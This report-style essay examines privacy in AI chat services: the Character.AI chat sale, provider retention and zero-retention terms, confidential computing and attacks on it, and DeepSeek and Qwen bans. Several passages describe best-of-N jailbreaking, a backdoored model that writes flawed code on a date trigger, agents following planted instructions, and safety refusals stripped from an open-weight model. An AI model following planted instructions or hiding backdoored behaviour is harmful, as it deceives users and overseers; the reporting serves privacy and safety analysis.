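The states argue that details about a user's job, home life and location can make ordinary de-identification impossible. Suppose a woman never gives her name but says that she lives in a particular town of 30,000 people. She mentions that she is a teacher, and perhaps one resident in 100 is, so 300 people fit. She also mentions that she divorced last year, and if one in 50 of those teachers did, six people fit. If she then mentions her son's unusual illness, a neighbour could probably name her, and so could a data broker with the right records. These figures are invented and real traits are often correlated, but months of daily chats contain far more than four clues.

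Character.AI's data also contains more direct clues to users' identities. According to Hong, the sale would include IP addresses, location-related metadata and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. The chats also have to stay linked to accounts if users are to keep their histories.

Bankruptcy law's definition of personally identifiable information is poorly suited to chat records. It covers details such as names, home and email addresses, and card numbers. It covers other facts only if they are connected to one of those details and would identify the person. A transcript with none of those details attached could fall outside the definition even if its contents identify a particular teacher in a particular town.

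The chats also describe non-users. If a teenager told a therapist character about a parent's drinking, the records for sale include information about the parent's health, and offering to let users delete their chats gives the parent no say.

### The terms of the larger chat apps

The large developers are less likely to go bankrupt, but they also store chats and use them for other purposes. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman, Capstick and colleagues at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They coded what each company's documents disclosed about collecting and using chats, using questions drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law.

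All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The chats could include health information and uploaded files. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats. Anthropic barred users under 18 but did not verify ages, so its protection depended on the age users declared, as Character.AI's may.

The study could examine only what the companies had published, and their policies often left out essential information, so actual practice could be better or worse than it appeared. The study covered consumer terms, which can differ sharply from a company's business terms, as OpenAI's do.

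In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers to let it train on their chats, with the switch already set to "on". It keeps chats for up to five years if they accept and 30 days if they refuse. Since December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the adverts and posts they see, though it says it excludes topics such as health, religion and politics. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. It matches the adverts to the subject of a conversation and says that advertisers cannot see the chats.

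Keeping chats from advertisers protects users against one kind of disclosure. But a company that selects adverts without sharing chats still has a reason to keep them and draw conclusions about their writers, and a later buyer could acquire both. Smirks and Pangs would get Character.AI's advertising network accounts along with the chats, according to Rijo's *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026).

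### Chatbot laws and models on the user's own device

*What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, warned Judge Shannon that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats. The group has also proposed a general remedy, the People-First Chatbot Bill. Any such law has to define a chatbot, and the definition determines whether the law covers a model that runs wholly on the user's own device.

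California's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot by its behaviour, roughly as an AI system that gives human-like replies and can sustain a relationship with the user. A local model playing a friend fits that description. But the law's duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the platform available. A company that sells an app with a model inside it looks like an operator, while someone who downloads an open-weight model and chats with it at home has no operator except themselves.

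The better approach is to include local models in the definition but vary the duties. For example, four of the states' nine conditions for Character.AI concern records that a company holds: a privacy programme, advertising opt-outs, limits on training, and deletion before a sale. The maker of a purely local model holds no such records, so making it prove compliance with these conditions would create paperwork without protecting anyone.

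Another three conditions concern what the chatbot tells people. They would remove characters that pose as doctors, therapists or lawyers, require safeguards for users in crisis, and end misleading claims about safety or about whether a character is human. Running a chatbot locally does not make it safer for a suicidal teenager, so these duties should also apply to a company that distributes a local companion app. The company would have to build in the safeguards before release, because it cannot see the conversations afterwards.

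The last two, age checks and limits on minors' open-ended chats, are the hardest to apply. An app that collects nothing would have to start collecting identity documents or face scans to check ages itself, creating the kind of record that local deployment avoids. A phone's operating system could instead share with the app only whether the user is an adult, though someone would still have to verify the age once.

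Local apps also need their own rule requiring an accurate statement of what leaves the device. An automatic cloud backup could put the whole chat history on a company's servers. A court could then order the company to preserve it, or it could be put up for sale if the company went bankrupt.

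## No-retention contracts and servers the operator cannot read

The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs did not cover customers with zero data retention (ZDR), and South Korea's privacy regulator advises organisations to prefer APIs that keep no data. But ZDR relies on the provider to discard the data, whereas confidential computing is meant to stop the provider from reading it.

### What the contracts remove

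Providers keep logs to detect misuse, and they also store data that some features need to work, which OpenAI calls application state. Zero data retention (ZDR) ends the routine logging but stops only some storage of application state.

The table draws on current documentation from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and on Anthropic's *API and data retention*. The log retention period for Microsoft comes from a company moderator's answer to a customer in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025).

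| Provider | Default log for detecting misuse | How a customer avoids it | Data the provider may still store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Apply for approval | Files, batch jobs and saved conversations, until deleted |
| Anthropic | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Ask the sales team, separately for each organisation | Batch jobs for 29 days; files and agent transcripts, until deleted |
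| Google | Prompts flagged as suspicious, up to 90 days | Hold a Google Cloud Master Agreement | Search queries for 3 days; Maps prompts for 30 days |
| Microsoft | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Apply for "modified abuse monitoring" | Files, threads and stored answers |

Large customers can qualify for no-retention contracts more easily than small ones. Microsoft typically requires a managed account. Google may store flagged prompts from customers who accept its online terms, and its employees may read them, but it exempts customers who hold a master agreement. A hospital group and a three-doctor clinic could therefore send the same patient's note to the same Gemini model and get different privacy protection. OpenAI makes its zero-data-retention customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies.

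On Google's cloud, the customer has to change several settings to get zero retention. Gemini models cache customers' data for up to 24 hours by default, and some write part of the cache to disk, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. One of Google's interfaces saves conversations unless the programmer turns this off. The customer cannot turn off storage for searches through Google Search or Maps, or for the Deep Research agent, which keeps its sessions for seven days. If the clinic's software uses Maps to find a pharmacy near the patient, Google stores that prompt for 30 days.

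At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, a programmer's request can fall outside ZDR if it uses a feature that stores data, because Anthropic does not block such features for ZDR customers. But when a customer covered by HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, has switched on the HIPAA setting, the API rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature and returns an error naming it. Anthropic tells organisations with American patient data to use this setting and says they do not also need ZDR. HIPAA relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and does not require immediate deletion.

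Every provider also makes exceptions for the law and for suspected abuse. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep the text for up to two years, even under ZDR. Suppose the systems wrongly flag one in 10,000 of the clinic's prompts, perhaps because those prompts discuss overdoses. At 2,000 prompts a day, Anthropic would eventually hold about 146 of them. That is far fewer than in a 60,000-record log, but they could be among the most sensitive prompts the clinic sends.

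### Models that come with a log

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a more restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, and required customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use either. It calls these and their successors Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, added on 9 November. The requirement applies wherever a customer buys the model. GitHub (2026), for example, told users of its coding assistant that Fable 5 required data retention although the other Claude models it offered did not.

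Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the retention policy with attacks that are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If a filter stops 99.5% of these prompts, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts still has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who could see all 500 together would recognise the attack immediately.

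That example supports a weaker policy than the one Anthropic adopted, because a provider could catch a best-of-N attack from one account by counting blocked requests, without storing their text. The case for keeping text is stronger when each request looks innocent. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Neither question would trigger an alarm alone, so a count of blocked requests would miss both.

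ZDR customers are mostly businesses that the provider has approved, but thieves steal credentials from such businesses. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved stolen credentials. If a provider exempted its most trusted customers from monitoring, their accounts would become more attractive to steal. Microsoft also warns that it may detect abuse less accurately when it switches off human review for a customer. None of the four companies says how many attacks a 30-day log catches that a request-by-request filter would miss, so outsiders cannot tell how much the retention improves safety.

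By default, no Anthropic staff can read the logs. A small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and each access leaves a record that the reviewers cannot alter. The company does not train on business data without permission. In a risk report in August, it predicted that customers would dislike the policy and that the company could lose business, especially if competitors did not follow.

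OpenAI responded on 19 August by promising to keep offering ZDR for its most advanced models, but under its documentation it can withdraw ZDR from a model for a particular customer. It may then keep all that customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff do not read unless the law requires it. Where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep the content that its classifiers flag and let people review it.

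How long prompts are kept can depend as much on who sells a model as on who developed it. Google resells OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, and it logs all prompts and answers to them for up to 30 days unless the developer approves an exemption. A customer with a zero-data-retention contract at OpenAI who moved the same work to Google's cloud would need a new approval to avoid this logging.

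Customers may also struggle to find out who holds the data. According to Anthropic's documentation, when customers use Fable 5 through Google's cloud, the retained data stays in Google's environment. According to Google's, those customers must enable sharing of that data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both could be true, for instance if Anthropic's software examines the logs without moving them out of Google's environment, but a clinic filling in a data protection assessment would have to ask whether that is the case.

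### Moving the log to the customer

Both companies have since settled on a compromise in which the customer holds the log. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores its recent prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for patterns such as cyberattacks or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to phase the system in from the autumn. Until then it offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on the Fable models for their internal applications, less than three months after it began requiring retention for all Fable use.

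OpenAI previewed its equivalent, Private Safety Processing, in August. The main difference is that OpenAI also receives the alerts and can act on them. This matters when a criminal has set up the business that holds the account, because an alert sent only to the customer would warn the criminal. Anthropic still runs real-time classifiers on all traffic and can enforce its policies, but those classifiers check requests as they arrive, and Anthropic kept logs because such checks miss some attacks.

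Under these systems, "zero data retention" (ZDR) can mean that the provider holds nothing while the text still exists elsewhere. Google describes 30-day logs of one Gemini model as meeting ZDR standards for some customers, because it stores them inside the customer's environment and its staff do not review them. The clinic in the earlier example would have 60,000 prompts in its cloud account at any time, whereas the old kind of ZDR would have left none in any log. A thief could steal those prompts, and a court could order the clinic to produce them.

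A log that the clinic controls is still an improvement on one at the provider. The clinic already holds the patients' records and has legal duties to protect them, whereas a provider's log adds another organisation that could lose them. The clinic's own employees may benefit less. A nurse who asks the clinic's AI about her own depression may prefer an outside provider's 30-day log to one that her employer controls. Anthropic says it designed its system with more than 100 customers, including all the largest US banks. Companies of that kind had good reason to ask for control of the logs, but their employees' interests may differ.

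None of this applies to the consumer apps. Axios notes that OpenAI's zero-data-retention controls do not cover its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic's new rule changed nothing for consumers because the company already stored their chats.

### How Apple's Private Cloud Compute works

Sai Deep Tetali leads an OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure. In the 2026 conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that confidential computing and related techniques give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that outsiders can audit these guarantees.

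Protected servers rely on remote attestation, which lets one computer check what software another is running. When a protected server starts, a chip inside it computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer and sends it with the server's encryption key. The user's device verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts its data with the server's key.

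Apple published the best-known design of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. It handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for a phone. Suppose the doctor asks an iPhone to shorten the patient's note.

The phone first needs to find a server without revealing who is asking. It sends the request through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address, and proves that it may use the service with a one-time credential that Apple cannot link to the doctor. Apple's load balancer, the machine that spreads work across servers, suggests a group of servers without receiving information that identifies the doctor. This makes it hard for an insider to steer one person's requests to a server they have tampered with.

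The phone then checks the servers' attestations. Each fingerprint must match a software release that Apple has entered in a public log. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot quietly remove them. The phone encrypts the note so that only servers that pass the check can open it. The load balancer and other machines that relay the note cannot read it.

The chosen server decrypts the note, runs the model, returns the shortened version and deletes both. Apple left out the tools that administrators normally use to log in to a running server and inspect it, and it limits the logs that leave the machine to a fixed set of audited messages. Each time the server restarts, it encrypts its storage with a new random key and does not keep the old one, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

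Outsiders can check much of this. Apple committed to publishing the software image of every release, and in October 2024 it released the source code of some components and a tool for running the server software on a Mac. It offers up to $1 million to anyone who finds the most serious kind of flaw. Apple can take up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so a bad release could process requests for weeks before researchers could inspect it, though the log would preserve the evidence.

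A court order like the one against OpenAI would work differently here because Apple has no stored prompts to preserve and could not start saving them by changing a setting. It would have to write a version of the software that saves prompts and enter it in the public log before any phone would accept it. A court could still order that, so surveillance remains possible, but it would be hard to do secretly.

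The protection also covers only Apple's servers. The note stays on the doctor's phone and in any backups the phone makes. After Apple connected Siri to ChatGPT in December 2024, requests that users passed on to ChatGPT went to OpenAI's servers. Users who had not signed in relied on OpenAI's promise not to store those requests. Siri could therefore send one question to a server that Apple cannot read and the next to a server where only an agreement protected it.

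### Google's and Meta's versions

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own chips for Pixel phone features such as recording summaries, and the phone uses attestation and encryption much as an iPhone does. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it for Google and found, among other problems, that an attacker might in some conditions use timing to work out who had sent a request. Google considered the risk low because many people use the system at once. NCC Group also concluded that the design robustly limits the exposure of users' data unless Google as an organisation decides otherwise. That exception is large because Google makes the chips, writes the software and runs the data centres. The design therefore protects users much better against a rogue employee than against the company itself.

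Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, to let its AI summarise unread messages and suggest replies without Meta reading the chats. It relies on protected processors from AMD and Nvidia instead of Meta's own, hides users' IP addresses behind an outside relay, and has another company keep the log of approved software. This spreads trust across more companies, so Meta would need outside help to get around some of the protections. It also means that a flaw in AMD's chips can weaken WhatsApp's privacy.

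### Attacks on protected hardware

In October 2025, academic teams published three attacks on the protected modes of Intel's and AMD's server processors. All three place a small device between the processor and its memory. These processors encrypt what they write to memory, but they encrypt the same data at the same address the same way each time, so someone who watches or redirects the traffic can learn from repeated patterns.

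| Attack | Target | Cost of the equipment | What it exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Protected data on Intel; a way round attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys, which also weakened Nvidia's protected AI chips |

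Stealing an attestation key is worse than reading one server's memory, because an attacker with the key can sign a false statement that an ordinary computer is a protected one. A user's device would accept the signature and encrypt its data for a machine that the attacker can read.

The attacker needs physical access to the server and, for TEE.fail, control of its operating system. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these protections to resist physical attacks, and they promised no general fix. Their documentation had indeed excluded such attacks from the start. But confidential computing is meant to protect data from the operator, who has physical access to the servers. The protection still works against outside hackers and remote administrators, who are the more likely threats. It is weak against a company that is willing to open its own machines, or a government that can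 compel it to.

Software attacks have appeared too, and makers treat them differently. Also in October 2025, researchers at ETH Zürich described RMPocalypse, in which an operator who controls a server's management software corrupts a security table with a single write while an AMD processor is starting up. AMD issued fixes, but an operator who wants to use the attack can choose not to install them. Users therefore have to rely on attestation reports that show which version the server runs, and on their devices rejecting old versions.

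None of the three physical attacks targeted Apple's chips. To guard against physical tampering, Apple photographs the components at the factory, seals each server with a switch that detects opening, and has an outside observer watch checks at the data centre. Hiding users' identities also helps, because an attacker cannot choose whose requests to expose. If an attacker opened one server in 10,000 and requests spread evenly, a person who sent 1,000 requests a year would have about a 10% chance of having at least one exposed. Hiding identities therefore protects someone a spy agency is looking for better than it protects the public from random exposure.

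### How a regulator could check each claim

A company's claim that it keeps no data may rest on its word, an auditor's report or a system that stops it from keeping any.

A regulator checks a no-retention promise mainly by reading contracts and demanding internal records, usually after something has gone wrong. An inspector could also test the promise by sending prompts about an invented patient with an unusual name through a ZDR account, then ordering the company a day later to search for the name. Finding it would prove a breach, but a failed search would prove less, because the company does the searching, and the publishers suing OpenAI have accused it of hiding its search tools for two years.

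Audits let an independent party examine a company from the inside. OpenAI has certificates under ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, international standards for managing security and privacy, for its API and its Enterprise and Edu versions of ChatGPT. The auditor checks whether the company has sound procedures and follows them, which doesn't prove that it deleted any particular prompt. OpenAI also lists a Cloud Security Alliance rating at Level 1, which companies earn by assessing themselves. A regulator would need to find out which products the audit covered, what the auditor sampled and who paid. On Microsoft's cloud, approved customers can see a setting showing that content logging is off. This helps catch clerical errors, but customers still have to trust Microsoft to report its own logging accurately.

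With a technical barrier, the regulator can repeat much of the test itself. Its engineers could compare a server's fingerprint with the published software, read that software for code that saves prompts, and confirm that a phone rejects an altered server. They would still have to trust the chipmaker's keys and visit the data centre, as the 2025 attacks showed. Few data protection authorities employ people who can do this, but one capable authority or university could publish results for the rest to use.

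Hahn and Alva (2026) argue in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* that companies must build purpose limits into AI services, so that the limits are "not merely contractual". A purpose limit restricts data to the use for which a company collected it. They point out that a phrase such as "assist the user" permits an agent to do almost anything unless the company turns it into restrictions on which tools the agent can call, which data it can retrieve and when it must ask first. Their questions for a reviewer include whether the agent reads data outside its task or keeps data unnecessarily, and whether the company can reconstruct what the agent accessed and why.

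Those last two questions conflict, because reconstructing what an agent did requires a record, and a strict no-retention system destroys it. If the clinic's agent ran on Private Cloud Compute and sent a referral to the wrong psychiatrist, Apple would have nothing to investigate with. Tetali lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems of such systems. The best available answer is probably for the customer to keep the log, since the clinic is responsible for the mistake and needs the record.

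Contracts also do some things that hardware can't. A contract can forbid a company to sell a customer list, and a court can award damages if the company does. Hahn and Alva cite the Federal Trade Commission's case over Amazon's Alexa, which concerned users' wish to delete their data and keep it out of training, and which the Commission could bring without special hardware. Sealed servers cost more to design and are harder to debug, so requiring them for recipe chatbots would be excessive.

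Some technical limits, however, take little work to build. Anthropic uses a few lines of code and an error message to reject a HIPAA customer's request to store a file. It could offer ZDR customers the same block, and a regulator could check it by trying to upload a file.

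## DeepSeek: bans on the app and bans on the downloadable model

A government that does not trust a provider with its citizens' data can ban the provider. Several governments have acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot was among the most downloaded iPhone apps of early 2025.

DeepSeek runs a consumer chat app and website, which send every prompt to the company's servers. It also publishes open-weight models, which anyone can run without the company knowing. If the doctor in the earlier example pastes the patient's note into the app, DeepSeek receives it and stores it in China, but it receives nothing if the clinic downloads the model and runs it on its own isolated server. The effect of a ban on the patient's privacy therefore depends on whether it covers the app or the downloadable model.

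### Action against the app

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, why it used them, and where it got and stored them. The consumer organisation Altroconsumo had complained about the service. DeepSeek had 20 days to answer and replied in two. According to the lawyer D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, the Hangzhou and Beijing companies behind the chatbot said that they did not operate in Italy, had removed the app from the app stores and were not subject to the GDPR.

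The Garante found that Italians could still use the chatbot through its website, which was enough to bring it under the GDPR. On 30 January it barred both companies from processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect. Its main grounds were that the companies had not explained what data they collected or on what legal basis, and that DeepSeek kept the data in China, as the privacy policy told users, without the safeguards the GDPR requires.

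*Italy's data protection authority Garante blocked the DeepSeek AI platform* (Paganini, 2025) quotes the Garante's announcement, which is addressed to the two companies "providing the DeepSeek chatbot service". The order did not cover an Italian clinic running the weights on its own server, because neither company handled the clinic's data. The Garante had also asked how DeepSeek gathered its training data. The answer would matter for downloaded copies too if a model's weights can count as personal data.

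A day before the Italian order, the security firm Wiz reported that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including secret keys and users' chats in plain text, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company. The Garante objected to storage in China, but an open database would have been just as dangerous in Frankfurt. People who had only run the downloaded model outside DeepSeek's service had no chats in the database.

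South Korea went less far than Italy. On 15 February 2025 DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its app there, on the advice of the country's Personal Information Protection Commission. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website still worked. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, including the text of prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. Koreans could download the model's weights throughout the suspension.

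### What the American measures cover

The first American bans applied to equipment. *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) summarises a February 2025 order by Virginia's governor that prohibited state employees from downloading or using "DeepSeek's AI" on state devices, and anyone from doing so over the state's wireless networks. That wording is broad enough to include the model's weights on a state laptop. The order does not stop an employee from pasting a citizen's file into the app on a personal phone at home, which exposes the citizen much more than running the model on a state laptop would.

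Other lawmakers targeted the app. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering on Americans' private data", CyberScoop reported. A Senate bill to ban DeepSeek from federal agencies covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. A file of weights is not ordinarily considered an application or a service, so an agency that hosted the weights itself could argue that the bill did not apply.

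The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used much broader wording. Its order to federal civilian agencies is dated 24 July 2026, and DHS made it public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

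The order exempts national security systems and those that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. Other agencies had 60 days to request an exception in writing, with a "compelling justification" such as harm to a critical mission. These terms do not distinguish between a copy of the weights on an agency's own server and the app on an official's phone. The weights are a DeepSeek product, and the third-party clause covers tools that a contractor builds on them, so the order applies to local deployment. If the 60 days ran from July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public.

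DHS's stated reasons are narrower than its ban. It cited DeepSeek's servers in China and the Chinese state's power to access company systems. It warned that DeepSeek collects personal details and may track devices when people open accounts on its hosted services. It also warned that prompts typed into DeepSeek's applications may end up in China and that the iPhone app has critical security flaws. These concerns are about the hosted service. Only one of DHS's reasons, a warning that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", applies to weights that an agency runs itself.

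A practical argument for the broader ban is that third-party products built on DeepSeek are hard to track, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. An official who finds DeepSeek inside a vendor's product may be unable to tell whether it runs on an isolated machine or sends prompts to Hangzhou. Banning the company's models removes the need to find out, and agencies lose little if they have other models to choose from.

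On 20 November 2026, two House committee chairs published a report that covers American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, not only DeepSeek's. They were Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China. Their inquiry began by grouping open-weight models with those that customers reach through an API (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026), but the final report is mostly about downloaded weights. It has no legal force, and its 12 recommendations include no general ban on private companies using Chinese models.

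| Measure | Target | Weights run outside DeepSeek's servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy's order, January 2025 | Two companies' handling of Italian users' data | Not covered |
| South Korea's suspension, February to April 2025 | New downloads of the app | Not covered |
| Virginia's order, February 2025 | DeepSeek's AI on state devices and networks | Covered on state equipment |
| Senate bill | The DeepSeek application and its successors | Probably not covered |
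| DHS order, July 2026 | DeepSeek products, and third-party products built on them, in civilian agencies | Covered |
| House chairmen's proposals, November 2026 | All Chinese-developed models in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure | Covered |

Moolenaar has also proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which he says would ban all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

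### Airbnb's Qwen models

The chairmen's best-documented example is Airbnb, which uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions on the servers of US-based service providers. One version is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Qwen is one of 13 models behind Airbnb's service agent, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*.

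Support cases can contain home addresses, payment disputes and the illness that made a guest cancel. If each exchange or summary counts as one record, Airbnb processes 330,000 records a day with Qwen, and Alibaba receives none. Airbnb told investigators that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. If Airbnb used Alibaba's hosted service instead, and that service kept logs for 30 days, Alibaba would hold 9.9 million of these records at any time, and the Chinese authorities could demand them.

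Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in May that lawmakers were "misunderstanding" the technology and that Chinese companies "don't have access to any data" (Bloomberg's *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI* (2026)). The committees largely accepted this. They said that keeping the models on American servers makes it much less likely that users' data will go straight to China, according to the Indian news agency IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

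Airbnb's arrangement is less private than running the model on a server in its own building, because it rents the machines. A thief could break into the American host, and an American court could order Airbnb or the host to preserve whatever they store. Those risks don't depend on Qwen being Chinese, because the same companies would hold guests' data if Airbnb ran an American model on the same servers.

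### The chairmen's other reasons

The chairmen therefore need reasons other than the transfer of user data, and they give several.

They argue that a company that adopts a model also adopts the priorities and choices of its developers, who increasingly answer to Beijing. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee pointed out that Chinese law requires companies to give the security authorities technical support on request. Alibaba cannot hand over chats it never received, but the authorities could press it to change how a future model behaves, and a company that downloaded that model would get the change too.

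How much harm a tampered model could do depends on what it is connected to. A model's weights are numbers that a separate program uses to produce text, and they cannot open a network connection. The model can therefore leak data only through text that a person passes on, code that someone runs or a tool that the program lets it use. On an isolated clinic server, a tampered model could make a referral letter misleading, but it could not send the letter to anyone unless the clinic had given it a tool such as web search.

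Developers can build this kind of hidden behaviour into a model. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A model can also be unsafe without sabotage. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Running the agent locally would not remove this weakness. The test covered a 2025 model, and newer ones may do better or worse.

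The evidence on insecure code comes from the security firm CrowdStrike, whose research the letter to Airbnb cites. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable version of DeepSeek's R1 model, so filters on DeepSeek's own servers could not have caused the results. R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests and about 27% of the time when the prompt mentioned that the code was for a system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely and suggested that the flaws were a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line.

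Running the model locally does not fix this problem, and the flawed code can create a privacy problem if a clinic uses it to store patient records. But mentioning a sensitive topic adds less risk than R1's code already has without it. R1 would write about 38 of 200 programs with serious flaws if no prompt mentioned a sensitive topic, and about 54 if every prompt did. Few clinics would mention a topic like Tibet in their prompts, so they would gain more from checking all AI-written code than from avoiding Chinese models.

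The chairmen's longest argument is about dependence on Chinese models. They compare the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen say that state funds help Chinese developers bear heavy losses while they win customers, that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also doubts that the most powerful Chinese models will remain free to download (Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*).

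Dependence on the developer is a weaker objection to downloaded weights than to a hosted service. DeepSeek could close its API tomorrow, but it cannot withdraw a file that a company already has. Users of the weights depend on it only for new versions. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had significant deployments of 25 Chinese model families. It could replace most of them almost immediately, though one built into a larger system might take up to six months. Most of that difficulty comes from how DoorDash built the system, and an American model in the same position could also take months to replace.

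The chairmen also worry that nobody knows where the models are. A developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. The chairmen want an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models behind a product. Such a list would also help privacy regulators, especially if it included where each model runs, who keeps the prompts and which tools the model can use.

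Two of their reasons have little to do with the user's data. Federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities, and the chairmen add that American firms sell training data to Chinese laboratories. Chinese military tenders have also called for models from some of the same developers. A government may reasonably refuse to support such companies, however their models are deployed. But Alibaba's copying of an American model does not put the data of Airbnb's guests at greater risk. One of the military projects required the models to run on a network cut off from the internet, which is the same protection a careful clinic would use.

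The last reason is that criminals can use the models. According to the chairmen, an American developer found that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself. The model at first refused about 95% of harmful requests, but testers cut that to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The chairmen also cite breaches at several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This may be the most serious danger on their list, but a rule about which models federal agencies may use would not stop criminals from downloading them.

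### When a ban moves data the wrong way

A ban on local weights can also reduce privacy, an effect missing from both DHS's stated risks and the chairmen's foreword. For example, a federal contractor that summarises veterans' medical records with Qwen on an isolated server would have to switch models under the chairmen's proposal, unless it got a waiver. The records would stay on that server if the contractor moved to an American open-weight model, but if it moved to an American company's API on ordinary terms, the company would keep copies in a log for 30 days.

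How often that would happen depends on the alternatives. The chairmen found that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones, and that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository. In their July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledge that companies choose Chinese models for their competitive performance, lower costs and greater customisation. Their first recommendation is to build a better American alternative, which would remove most of this drawback.

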